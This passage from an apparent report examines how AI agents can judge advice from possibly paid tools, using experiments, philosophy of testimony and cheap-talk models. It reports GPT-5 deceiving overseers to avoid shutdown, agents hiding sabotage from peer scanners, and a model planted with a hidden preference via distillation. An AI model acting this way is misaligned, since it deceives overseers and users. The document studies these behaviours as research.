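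Wang treats this experiment as exploratory and ran it on kinds of tool where earlier trials had shown large effects, so the figures are probably too high. The agents also had no prices or ratings to go by, so a label could influence their choices more. Labels seem to matter less when the agent has a firm criterion. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) gave open-weight agents an explicit decision rule and found that sponsored labels had only a small effect. It suggests the rule as a possible reason but did not test agents without one. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, telling the agents to ignore position and put price first also reduced the advantage a product got from the "Overall Pick" tag.

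Whom the agent thinks it works for may also matter. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?*, varied the party that a shopping agent represents. Pouryousef and colleagues report that the penalty for a sponsored label weakens when the system prompt names a booking platform as the agent's principal. That is a reasonable response to a change of principal, but a shopper who uses the platform's own agent can't count on it to be wary of the platform's ads.

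These reactions discourage operators from labelling ads. Unravelling requires an agent to trust a silent adviser less than one that discloses a modest interest, but the agents in these experiments penalise labelled items and not unlabelled ones. An operator that labels its ads therefore loses sales to one that doesn't. For labels to spread, agents would have to become more suspicious of unlabelled results where paid ones are common, or somebody would have to punish operators for omitting labels.

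### Exposing a preference that came from training

An operator can't label a preference it doesn't know its model has. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) developed a way to expose such preferences and tested it on models in which they had planted one.

The researchers planted a preference in a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by instructing it to always answer "Fanta" when asked for its favourite soda. They then trained a second copy, without the instruction, to match the first copy's probabilities for each next token in sequences of numbers. The second copy picked up the preference, even though anyone inspecting the training text would have found nothing about Fanta or other drinks. The researchers stopped the training when the second copy named Fanta in about half of its answers to questions about soda but hardly ever mentioned it elsewhere.

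The method compares the suspect model with the original it came from. For a prompt x and a possible next token y, the difference between them is, up to a constant:

Δ(y, x) = log p_suspect(y | x) − log p_original(y | x)

Talaei and colleagues treat this difference as the sum of two parts. One is the planted preference, which pushes towards the same few words whatever the prompt. The other is the many small, scattered changes left by the rest of the training, and these help to hide the preference on unrelated prompts.

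The researchers attach a trainable component of at most 16 tokens of context to the original model and train it to imitate the suspect model on 5,000 ordinary instructions. The component is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mainly learns the consistent one. With it attached, the original model shows the preference more openly than the suspect did. Much larger components worked less well because they also learned the changes that hide the preference.

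Automated auditors then questioned each model in 30 sessions. The rates below are the shares of sessions in which an auditor named the planted preference.

| Planted preference and model | Auditor | Suspect model | After the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanta, Llama | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta, Llama | AuditBench | 17% | 67% |
| Owls, Llama | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls, Llama | AuditBench | 13% | 30% |
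| Fanta, Qwen3 | Petri | 8% | 47% |
| Owls, Qwen3 | Petri | 12% | 40% |

Questioning the suspect model more often to get the same result also raises the risk of false alarms. In about a quarter of their sessions, the auditors reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. At that rate, someone who ran ten sessions and accepted any positive finding would have a 94% chance of getting this false alarm at least once. Counting how often a finding recurs helps only a little, since Petri found the real preference for Fanta in 33% of sessions. The auditors were also told that the model had, or might have, a hidden behaviour, which may have encouraged them to find one.

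The method makes a real preference recur often enough to stand out, but the published results cover only models with a planted preference, so they don't establish how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that has no hidden preference. Talaei and colleagues also planted the preferences with a technique that suits their detector unusually well, and they expect that biases introduced in other ways may be harder to expose.

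An agent that calls a shopping tool can't use this method, because the method requires the original model and the suspect's output probabilities. A company choosing a model to build on might have both. Even then, the test examines only what training put into the model, so an operator could add a system prompt that favours a sponsor after the model passes.

### Asking the adviser

The agent can ask the adviser whether anyone pays for the recommendation. An admission is useful evidence, because an unpaid adviser has little reason to make one. A denial is much weaker evidence, since a paid adviser may deny payment as readily as an unpaid one, and may do so sincerely if it has no record of the payment.

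People are poor at judging such answers. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 judges tried to tell lies from truths without special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies but also called 39% of the truths lies, so a verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of 47/39, or about 1.2. If the chance of a lie was 30% beforehand, that verdict raises it to 34%.

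These figures describe people judging other people, and an agent may do better or worse. It can't study an adviser's face or voice, but it can ask the same question many times, in fresh conversations and as different customers. Talaei and colleagues instructed Petri to use short, isolated questions because longer conversations tended to obscure the preference. Repeated questioning works when a bias makes answers suspiciously uniform or when a false story changes between tellings. But a model that follows an instruction to deny its sponsorship can do so consistently.

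Some evidence also suggests that a model may be less honest with another model than with a person. In a small test, GPT-5 played the AI leader of a team and had to explain a failure it had caused, knowing that an honest answer might get it shut down. It deceived a human overseer in 56% of runs and an AI overseer in 94%. When an AI overseer conducted the review for a human director, the rate was 58%, compared with 90% for an AI director.

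So an agent might get more honest answers by making clear that it acts for a person. But the test covered one model in two similar situations, both of which gave the model a reason to protect itself. A shopping tool that earns a commission has a different incentive. Newer models also recognised the test too often to give usable results.

### Deception games among agents

In other experiments, several agents work together while one secretly works against the group. These experiments are closer to the agent's problem, because the others must use messages and finished work to decide whom to believe.

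Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a sabotage game in the AI Village, a project where agents built on different companies' models share a group chat. Twelve agents developed a computer game together. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and those that rolled a 1 became saboteurs for the day. A saboteur had to slip a reference to an egg into the computer game without being caught, while the others could call meetings and vote out a suspect.

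Two saboteurs succeeded, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each on its second attempt. The other agents had built scanners that searched new code for egg-related words, so Opus 4.6 hid an egg in a visual shape. The group caught four other models. It also voted unanimously to remove GPT-5, which was never a saboteur. Technical problems had made GPT-5 unusually quiet, and DeepSeek-V3.2 became so convinced of its guilt that it claimed to find an "egg" pattern in the blank spaces of GPT-5's code.

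*How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a more serious task, in which six agents, all running the same OpenAI model, had to produce a scientific report on random networks. One agent had a private briefing that presented five distortions of the data as essential scientific standards. The experimenter used this trick because the model refused direct instructions to commit fraud. The experiment had six runs with the briefing and five without.

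The team's response depended heavily on the saboteur's job. When the saboteur produced raw data, the others caught the distortions by comparing its output with theory or with their own calculations. In one run they submitted an incomplete study rather than use its results. When the saboteur did the analysis, the auditor objected that it had rescaled the figures without documenting the change. The saboteur then documented the change and kept it, and the auditor signed off. When the saboteur was the auditor, the final data were the corrupted version.

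The auditors tended to check whether every step was recorded and less often asked whether it was justified. The auditor accepted the rescaling once it was documented, although the figures were as distorted as before. Recalculating the figures would have exposed the problem, but questioning the saboteur's honesty would not have, because it had accepted its briefing as correct practice and was not lying.

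These games show that current models can hide a goal from other models, and that a group of agents can agree that an innocent member is guilty. They can't establish how often either happens, because each covered only a few runs, the dice gave some models several turns as saboteur and others none, and all six agents in the scientific study ran the same model. A person also assigned the hidden goal in both games, so the results don't indicate how often real advisers have one.

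The suspicion that suits a game would be excessive in most markets. With an ordinary six-sided die, each agent in the AI Village game had a one in six chance of being a saboteur. Suppose an agent's questioning exposes 80% of advisers with a hidden interest and wrongly accuses 20% of honest ones. In the game, 44% of its accusations would be correct. If only one adviser in a hundred had a hidden interest, about 4% would be.

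## How far a recommendation should change the agent's mind

An agent can rarely tell from labels, silence or questioning whether an adviser has a hidden interest, so it usually has to weigh a recommendation without knowing who stands to gain from it. How far the recommendation should change the agent's mind depends on the adviser's credibility, which combines competence and honesty.

### Competence and honesty

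Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics and varied the source named at the end of each. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. Beforehand, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer as trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

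Across the four topics, a net 23.0% of opinions moved towards the article's position when the article came from a trusted source, and 6.6% when it came from a distrusted one. The students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source. The effect varied a good deal by topic, and each figure for a single topic is based on about 30 students. On submarines, the net change was 36% for the trusted source and zero for the distrusted one, but on the future of cinemas, a distrusted gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

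The students rated only how trustworthy each source was, which mixes knowledge with honesty. Oppenheimer presumably knew more about atomic engineering than *Pravda*'s writers did and had less reason to mislead American readers. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) says a reliable informant must be both competent, meaning they have genuine information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it. An informant who doesn't care whether a statement is true fails this second condition, honesty, just as a liar does. So does one who misleads by omission. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues) gives the example of a researcher with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not.

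Both conditions depend on the subject and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues describe someone who is generally trustworthy about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. They add that people often rely on a general impression of a person because finer judgments take effort. An agent that gave each tool a single trust score would make the same simplification. A shopping tool may describe a laptop's memory and screen accurately but still give dishonest advice about which laptop to buy.

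A tool that picks laptops at random and an expert tool that recommends whatever it is paid to recommend both have a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither should change the agent's mind. The agent can still get useful advice from the expert tool by asking about a product where nobody has paid to influence its recommendation, whereas the random tool is no help on any subject.

### Trust or suspicion by default

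Philosophers have long argued about whether a hearer may believe a stranger without evidence that the stranger is reliable. In 1993, Tyler Burge argued that people are entitled to accept what others present as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. Graham (2018) explains in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* that Burge bases this entitlement on reliability. Accepting what others say produces mostly true beliefs when people's abilities are working normally in normal conditions, and a hearer can rely on this without first proving it.

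Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, argues that a hearer needs evidence that the speaker is trustworthy about the particular statement. She calls a right to trust speakers without such evidence "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Roughly, a speaker is trustworthy about a statement if it would be true were she to make it on that occasion. Her trustworthiness must come from something about her, such as her knowledge and character, so a lucky guess doesn't count.

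Fricker argues that people often do have an independent way to confirm that a speaker is trustworthy. This answers the argument that people must be entitled to trust without confirmation, because they often gain knowledge from what others tell them and generally have no such way to check. Nobody can show from scratch that testimony as a whole is reliable, because everyone learned language and much else by simply trusting others. But a hearer needs evidence about only one speaker on one occasion, and often has it, for example from earlier statements that turned out to be true.

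Fricker rejects the premise that a hearer can't check whether a speaker is trustworthy, but it is closer to the truth for an agent that calls an unfamiliar tool and has only a name and the operator's own description. That isn't enough to justify default trust, because the argument also needs the premise that the tool's recommendations often yield knowledge. Few people would deny this of human conversation, but it is in doubt for unknown shopping tools. If the agent can't check the tool, and nobody has shown that such tools are usually right, the agent may have to conclude that it doesn't know which laptop is best.

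Burge's appeal to normal conditions also applies differently when the adviser is a model. A person speaking normally is usually trying to say something true, but a model working normally follows its operator's instructions, so it can give bad advice without malfunctioning. In the flight-booking experiment, the operator's instructions led most models to recommend the overpriced flight.

Another argument for default trust is that a shared language could not exist unless people mostly used it truthfully. Sperber and colleagues trace this argument to the philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson. It may hold for language as a whole, but it gives little reason to trust any particular kind of statement. If every shopping tool misused the phrase "best value", the phrase would keep its meaning because people use it honestly elsewhere.

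Sperber and colleagues also argue that someone who trusts until there is reason for doubt must already be vigilant to notice the reason. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where people can trust one another not to collide because everyone keeps half an eye on everyone else. An agent that trusts by default would have to watch all the time for signs that an adviser has an interest in the outcome. If that interest leaves no sign, the agent would trust a bought adviser as fully as an honest one.

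Vigilance also affects how advisers behave. Sperber and colleagues think most communication is honest partly because audiences are alert enough that dishonesty isn't worth the risk. If agents generally accepted the recommendations they got from tools, the tools' operators would have more to gain from selling those recommendations.

Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, uses research on lie detection to argue that people who monitor speakers for trustworthiness do no better than people who trust blindly. That is a good reason not to judge an adviser by how sincere it sounds. It is a weaker reason to ignore evidence about who pays the adviser or how its earlier recommendations turned out, because an agent can use that evidence without having to detect lies from how the adviser sounds.

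Much of this dispute is about when a hearer may believe something outright. An agent can instead believe it to a degree. Its default is then the probability it assigns, before seeing any evidence about this adviser, that somebody has paid to influence its advice. An agent that trusts by default sets that probability near zero, and one that is suspicious by default sets it high.

### An adviser that may have been bought

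Suppose a product is as likely to be good as bad. An honest adviser recommends a good product with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If the seller has bought the adviser, it always recommends the product. The agent can't tell which kind of adviser it has, and puts the probability that the seller has bought it at h. The likelihood ratio of a recommendation is then:

((1 − h) × 0.9 + h) / ((1 − h) × 0.2 + h)

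The top of the fraction (for a good product) and the bottom (for a bad one) each count honest and bought advisers together.

| Chance that the seller has bought the adviser (h) | Likelihood ratio of "buy" | Belief that the product is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 3.25 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 2.11 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | 54% |

Even a little suspicion considerably weakens a recommendation as evidence. As h goes from 0 to 0.1, the top of the fraction rises only from 0.90 to 0.91, while the bottom rises from 0.20 to 0.28. Honest advisers seldom recommend bad products and bought ones always do, so at h = 0.3 about two thirds of the recommendations for bad products come from bought advisers.

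Doubts about an adviser's honesty limit how far its recommendation should move the agent, however competent the adviser is. The top of the fraction is never more than 1 and the bottom is never less than h, so the ratio can't exceed 1/h. At h = 0.3, even an adviser that never makes an honest mistake has a ratio of 3.3, which raises the agent's confidence to 77%. The agent may then gain more by finding out who pays the adviser than by switching to a more capable one that raises the same doubts.

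The recommendation is also evidence about the adviser. At h = 0.3, a "buy" recommendation raises the probability from 30% to 44% that the seller has bought the adviser, because bought advisers recommend buying more often.

Nobody has a good estimate of h for the tools that agents use. Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of ads on 0.57% of open MCP servers. If h were that low, the ratio would be 4.4 and the agent could ignore the problem. It is probably much higher when the agent is shopping, but a rough figure may be enough. For example, if the agent needs to be 60% sure before it buys, it can act on the recommendation as long as h is below about 0.55.

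Advice against a product works differently, because an adviser that the seller has bought never gives it. An honest adviser says "do not buy" about 10% of good products and 80% of bad ones. If h is the agent's probability that the seller has bought the adviser, the chance of hearing "do not buy" is (1 − h) × 0.1 for a good product and (1 − h) × 0.8 for a bad one, a ratio of 1 to 8. The h cancels out, so the agent's belief that the product is good falls from 50% to 11% however suspicious it was beforehand (unless it was certain that the seller had bought the adviser).

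This holds only if the agent knows which recommendation the adviser's incentive favors. A rival could have paid the adviser to discourage buyers. Suppose the total probability that anyone has paid the adviser stays at 30%, and an adviser paid by a rival always says "do not buy".

| Who may have bought the adviser | Belief after "buy" | Belief after "do not buy" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seller | 68% | 11% |
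| Only a rival | 82% | 30% |
| Either, with equal probability | 73% | 24% |

If only a rival seller could be paying the adviser, a recommendation to buy keeps its full weight, but a warning against buying loses much of its weight. If the agent can't tell who might be paying, both lose some weight. Learning which products an adviser has an interest in can therefore help, even when the agent can't tell whether that interest has affected the advice.

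The bought advisers in the example are cruder than real ones. In the flight-booking experiment, models instructed to favour sponsors often recommended the better flight anyway. If a bought adviser recommended 95% of good products and 60% of bad ones, the agent's belief at h = 0.3 would rise to 74% rather than 68%. The example also assumes that the adviser's behaviour is fixed, but an adviser may change what it says depending on how much it expects the agent to discount its advice.

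### A model of mixed motives

Most advisers are neither wholly honest nor wholly bought. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, give a mathematical model of advice from people who care somewhat about the listener and somewhat about themselves. It has a speaker, who chooses what to say, and a listener, who reasons back from the speaker's words to what is probably true. It starts with what the speaker wants:

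R_joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

Here, a is an action the listener might take, such as buying laptop A. R_L(a) is what the listener would gain from it, and R_S(a) is what the speaker would gain, for example a commission. λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence. At λ = 1 the speaker cares only about the listener's gain, and at λ = 0 only about its own.

The speaker then chooses a message u with a probability that depends on how well the message serves those wants:

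P(u) ∝ exp(β × Σ R_joint(a) × π(a | u))

π(a | u) is the probability that a naive listener, who takes every message at face value, would do a after hearing u. The sum over all the listener's possible actions gives the speaker's average payoff from sending u to this listener. β sets how consistently the speaker picks the message with the highest payoff, and at β = 0 the choice is random. The exponential function, exp, turns the payoffs into positive numbers, and ∝ means that these numbers still have to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

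The actual listener is not naive and applies Bayes' rule:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

The left side is what the listener believes about its own gains after hearing the message. On the right, the first factor comes from the speaker's formula, P(R_L) is what the listener believed about its own gains beforehand, and P(R_S) and P(λ) are its beliefs about the speaker's gains and benevolence. A listener who doesn't know the speaker's motives averages over the possible motives, weighting each by its probability, and an agent with an unfamiliar adviser would have to do the same.

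To put numbers in the formulas, suppose that one of two laptops, A and B, suits the principal and is worth 1, while the other is worth 0. The agent initially considers each equally likely to be the suitable one. Let β be 2, and let a naive buyer always follow the adviser's recommendation. The adviser recommends A, on which it may earn a commission worth 1.

If A is the right laptop, an adviser with λ = 0.5 that earns the commission gets a payoff of 1 from recommending A and 0 from recommending B, so the formula gives an 88% probability that it recommends A. If B is the right laptop, it gets 0.5 either way, from the commission if it recommends A and from the buyer's benefit if it recommends B, so the probability that it recommends A is 50%. The likelihood ratio is 88/50, or about 1.8, which raises the agent's probability that A is right to 64%.

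| Benevolence (λ) | Belief that A is right, no commission | Belief that A is right, commission on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 79% |
| 1 | 88% | 88% |

The commission lowers the agent's belief that the recommended laptop is better because it offers a second explanation for the recommendation. This effect is smaller when the adviser is more benevolent. A wholly selfish adviser's recommendation is uninformative even without a commission, because the adviser then has no reason to prefer either laptop.

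*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, a 2025 paper by the same researchers, tests whether people reason this way. The researchers divided 626 American adults among three scenarios. In one, a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommends a credit card and earns a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signs up. The other two involve an estate agent who earns a commission and a doctor who takes payments from a drug company. Participants trusted the advice less as the payment grew, but the payment mattered less when it went to someone close to them.

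In each scenario, the participants' average answers across the 16 combinations had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the model's predictions. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Averages hide a lot of variation, though, and the mean correlation for individual participants was 0.60. A much simpler rule, benevolence minus payment, fit the answers just as well.

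The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 555 people, in which the speaker and the listener gained together. In one scenario, the card company split the bonus equally between them. Larger bonuses made people trust the advice more, as the model predicts. The simple rule predicts less trust, and its predictions ran opposite to people's answers in all three scenarios, though not always significantly.

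Before an agent discounts a paid recommendation, it needs to know the terms of the payment as well as its size. A shopping tool that earns its fee only if the buyer keeps a laptop, for example, has a financial reason to give good advice.

The model assumes that the speaker knows which option is best for the listener, so it accounts for honesty but not competence. An earlier paper by Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, *Epistemic trust*, modelled how children judge an informant's knowledge and intentions together. An agent needs to judge both, because a tool built to help the user can still recommend the wrong laptop if its database is out of date.

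### Whether language models discount interested advice

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on language models, each closer to real advice than the last.

The first experiment used a counting game from *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* (Watson and Morgan, 2024), which studied people. One player looks at a picture of blue and yellow circles and estimates how many more are blue. A second player sees a harder picture with the same answer, makes a guess, and then sees a number from the first player. The number is either advice, which may be a lie, or the first player's real answer, which the second player sees secretly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles.

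Both models moved their guesses less after advice than after a secretly seen answer, and they moved further when the two players shared the reward than when they competed for it, so they clearly took some account of motive. But when they reasoned in writing before answering, they moved much further in response to either kind of number. In three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way, compared with about 35% for people. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that reasoning can amplify trust. Some of the extra movement may be sensible, because the models' own first guesses were right less often than people's and the other player had seen an easier picture.

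In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues gave ten models the credit card, house and medicine scenarios. Each model rated the quality of the recommended option for all 16 combinations of speaker and payment. In separate conversations, it rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much each payment would matter to the speaker. The researchers put the ratings from the separate conversations into the vigilance model and checked whether its predictions matched the quality ratings each of the ten models had given.

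Four large models without built-in reasoning did well whether or not the prompt asked them to reason in writing first, with average correlations between 0.79 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 0.91 (GPT-4o). Three small models scored between 0.29 and 0.61. The three models with built-in reasoning did worse than the four large ones. o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33.

DeepSeek-R1's average combines very different results for two roles. The correlation was 0.79 when the scenario addressed the model as the person receiving the advice, but −0.14 when a user described receiving the advice and asked for the model's opinion. In the second role, the model in effect ignored who the speaker was and what the speaker earned. An agent that acts for a principal is closer to that second role.

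In the third experiment, the researchers asked three models for the same kinds of ratings on 300 randomly chosen paid product promotions from YouTube videos. They removed the brand names so that the models could not rely on what they already knew. The ranges below cover both roles, each with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Correlation in the scenarios | Correlation on real sponsorships | The same, with a reminder about motives |
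|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The reminder was a one-sentence instruction to consider why the channel was recommending the product, particularly its intentions and incentives. It improved the correlation significantly in 8 of 12 cases but never brought it near the level in the scenarios. The correlations were also generally higher for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest, which suggests that other material in a long sales pitch distracts the models from the motive behind it.

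This drop is large, but it may overstate how much judgment the models lost. A real pitch describes the product, and a model that rates the product on that description is using evidence that the vigilance model leaves out. All 300 speakers were also paid, so their incentives probably varied less than those in the scenarios, which ranged from nothing to $1,000. Finally, each sponsorship came in a separate conversation, while the scenarios put all 16 combinations in one, where a model could easily see what was changing.

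The correlations in the second and third experiments measure whether a model's ratings are consistent with one another. They don't show that it discounts advice by the right amount, because a model that discounted everything half as much as it should could still have a perfect correlation. Nobody checked whether the sponsored products were good.

The models are also old, and the poor results for reasoning models come from some of the earliest ones, so they may not apply to current agents. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, adapted the three experiments to language teaching, where a tutor's motives may affect the advice, but they again used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Robinson and colleagues instead studied agents that have to act on the advice. The contrast between the two settings will probably still hold for newer models. A model may discount advice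 sensibly when the question mentions a $1,000 bonus, but still fail to account for possible payment when it reads an ordinary sales pitch.

### How people weigh advice

Wu and colleagues also found that the large non-reasoning models' ratings correlated above 0.9 with people's. This is only partly good news, because people are not especially good at weighing advice.

People tend to give other people's opinions too little weight compared with their own. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, a term from work by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger in 2000. Watson and Morgan asked whether vigilance against deception could explain it. They found that competition made advice less honest and less influential, so people do respond to motives. But in the figures Wu and colleagues give for the human game, people moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards an answer they had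 secretly seen. That answer could not be a lie, and it came from someone with an easier picture. Fear of deception therefore seems to explain only a small part of the discount.

*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) describes an experiment that found a different fault. In it, 307 people guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. Each person had a computerised adviser that named a colour. Half of the advisers were always right, and the others were right only half the time. The first round of advice was free, and participants could then pay a small price for the same adviser's help with a second ball.

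The first advice was evidence of the adviser's quality. With seven green balls in the jar, a perfect adviser says "blue" 30% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. Hearing "blue" should therefore lower the probability that the adviser is perfect from 50% to 38%. The adviser would then be right about 69% of the time, slightly less often than someone who always guesses green, so its next tip is no longer worth buying.

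Participants hardly reacted to this clue. About half did not change their opinion of the adviser at all, and the first tip did not affect how often people bought or followed the second. Participants changed their guesses in response to advice whatever they thought of its quality. They followed "green" more readily than "blue", as they should have, so they were not simply obeying. They used the advice to learn about the ball but mostly neglected what it implied about the adviser.

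The advisers in this experiment were machines with nothing to gain, so the results are about competence rather than honesty. Participants also were not paid to report their beliefs about the adviser accurately, so those reports are less reliable than their guesses.

Someone can give advice too little weight and also ignore its quality. If they give all advice a similar, moderate weight, they will underuse the best of it and overuse the worst. Bregolin and colleagues connect their results to earlier experiments in which people overvalued poor information and undervalued good information. An agent that copied human habits would probably give 4.5-to-1 advice and 1.2-to-1 advice about the same influence.

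Even a correct discount may not last. When Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net changes of about 12% for the trusted sources and 14% for the distrusted ones. They suggest that people still remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source that had made them doubt it.

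An agent that keeps notes between tasks can lose the link between a conclusion and its source as soon as it writes the conclusion down. For example, a tool that was probably paid to recommend a laptop might move the agent from 50% to 54% confidence that the laptop is the best value. If the agent writes down "this laptop is the best value", it will later read that as a firm conclusion. The note has to include the 54% and the name of the tool for the agent to keep discounting the advice.

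## What can be learned from an adviser that wants something else

An adviser can choose its words with the agent's reaction in mind, which the calculations with bought advisers left out. If agents routinely cut a tool's estimates by 10%, its operator can inflate them to compensate, and agents may come to expect that too. Economists look for the point where this settles, called an equilibrium. At that point, neither side can gain by changing its own behavior while the other's stays the same, whether that means the adviser sending different messages or the agent reading them differently.

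### Cheap talk

A message is cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a message can convey when the adviser knows more than the listener and wants something different.

Suppose an agent has to rent a server, and the adviser has studied how much computing the principal needs. The right size is a number x between 0 and 1, and the agent initially considers every value equally likely. If it rents size a, its loss is (a − x)², so big mistakes are much worse than small ones. The adviser's operator earns a percentage of the rent and would like the agent to rent b more than it needs, so the adviser's loss is (a − x − b)². The operator doesn't want to oversell without limit, perhaps because customers cancel servers that are much too big. The agent knows b but not x.

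Exact advice can't last in this situation. Suppose b = 0.1 and the right size is 0.5. If the agent took the adviser's figures literally, the adviser would report 0.6. If the agent then subtracted 0.1 from every figure, the adviser would add 0.2 instead of 0.1.

Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the adviser in effect divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which one x falls in. With these losses, each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it. The largest possible number of intervals, and so of distinguishable messages, is the largest N for which:

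2N(N − 1)b < 1

For b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 when N is 2 and 1.2 when N is 3, so the adviser has only two useful messages. The lengths of the two intervals differ by 0.4 and add up to 1, so the intervals run from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The agent rents the midpoint of the interval the adviser indicates, which is 0.15 for "small" and 0.65 for "large".

The split has to be where the adviser does equally well with either message. If x is 0.3, the adviser wants the agent to rent 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65. If x is 0.2, it wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it does better by truthfully saying "small".

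Without advice, the agent would rent 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average. The two messages reduce that loss to 0.031 and also reduce the adviser's average loss from 0.093 to 0.041. If the adviser could make exact figures believable, the agent would lose nothing and the adviser would lose 0.01, so both are worse off because the adviser can't.

The number of messages falls quickly as the bias grows, from seven at b = 0.01 to four at 0.04 and two at 0.1. At 0.25 or more, the adviser can convey nothing. These are upper limits, because there is always an equilibrium in which the agent ignores the adviser and the adviser has no reason to say anything informative.

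Coarse advice can be credible when precise advice is not. An adviser that can report any figure will exaggerate slightly, but one that can say only "small" or "large" would have to exaggerate a lot, which often takes the agent past the size the adviser wants. An agent may do better to ask an interested adviser for a broad category, and to treat a figure like 0.62 as if it indicated only a broad category.

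Making advice vague doesn't by itself make it credible. An operator that earns money only from a sale wants its model to say "buy" every time, even though "buy" or "do not buy" is the coarsest advice possible. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare cover this case, in which the adviser's preferences don't depend on the truth. Such an adviser can still convey information, but only through messages that serve it equally well. For example, a tool that earns the same commission on two laptops gains nothing by recommending the worse one, so its comparison may be useful even if its advice to buy a laptop at all is worthless. If the agent's gain is always the adviser's loss, the agent does no better by listening to the advice than by ignoring it.

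### Doubt about the adviser's incentives

The agent in this model knows exactly how biased its adviser is, which is seldom true of an agent calling a tool. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, assume instead that an investor can't tell whether a stock analyst is biased or shares the investor's interests. They find that any such doubt makes full revelation of the analyst's information impossible, even when the analyst is unbiased.

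The server example shows why. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the adviser is unbiased and a 20% chance that it has a bias of 0.1, and that the agent has been taking its figures literally. A report of 0.7 comes either from an unbiased adviser that found 0.7 or from a biased one that found 0.6, so the agent should rent 0.68. But an unbiased adviser that found 0.7 wants the agent to rent 0.7, so even it now has a reason to report slightly more than it found.

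In Morgan and Stocken's model, broad categories like those brokerages use emerge without anyone imposing them. Under certain conditions, unbiased analysts can make bad news believable, but never good news. A biased analyst will copy any message that makes a stock look better but has much less reason to copy one that makes it look worse. The earlier calculation for "do not buy" gave a similar result, and it too holds only if the agent knows which way a bias would point.

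### When disclosing the bias makes things worse

An agent can be worse off when its adviser is required to disclose its bias. *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarasz, 2008) compares a rule that forces advisers to reveal their bias with an arrangement in which the agent can learn about it only from the advice. In both cases, the adviser is well informed and its messages are cheap talk. In many situations, both the agent and the adviser do better without the rule.

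Suppose half of all server advisers benefit most when the agent rents 0.25 too much, and the other half when it rents 0.25 too little, perhaps because their operators charge a flat fee and pay for the hardware. If every adviser discloses its bias, none can convey any information, because a bias of 0.25 is already too large. The agent always rents 0.5 and loses 0.083 on average.

If the biases stay hidden, advisers can convey useful information with two messages, "small" and "large". The agent rents about 0.31 when it hears "small" and 0.69 when it hears "large". Advisers that favour big servers say "large" whenever x is above 0.25, and those that favour small ones say it only when x is above 0.75. On average, x is 0.69 when advisers say "large", so the agent interprets the message correctly. Its average loss falls to 0.048, and the advisers' average loss falls from 0.146 to 0.064.

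Hiding the adviser's bias helps because the agent then reacts less strongly to its advice. If the agent knew that the adviser favoured big servers, it would take "small" as strong evidence that the principal needs very little and rent almost nothing, so the adviser would never say "small". If the adviser might instead favour small servers, the agent still rents 0.31 when it hears "small", which an adviser that favours big servers can accept if the principal needs very little.

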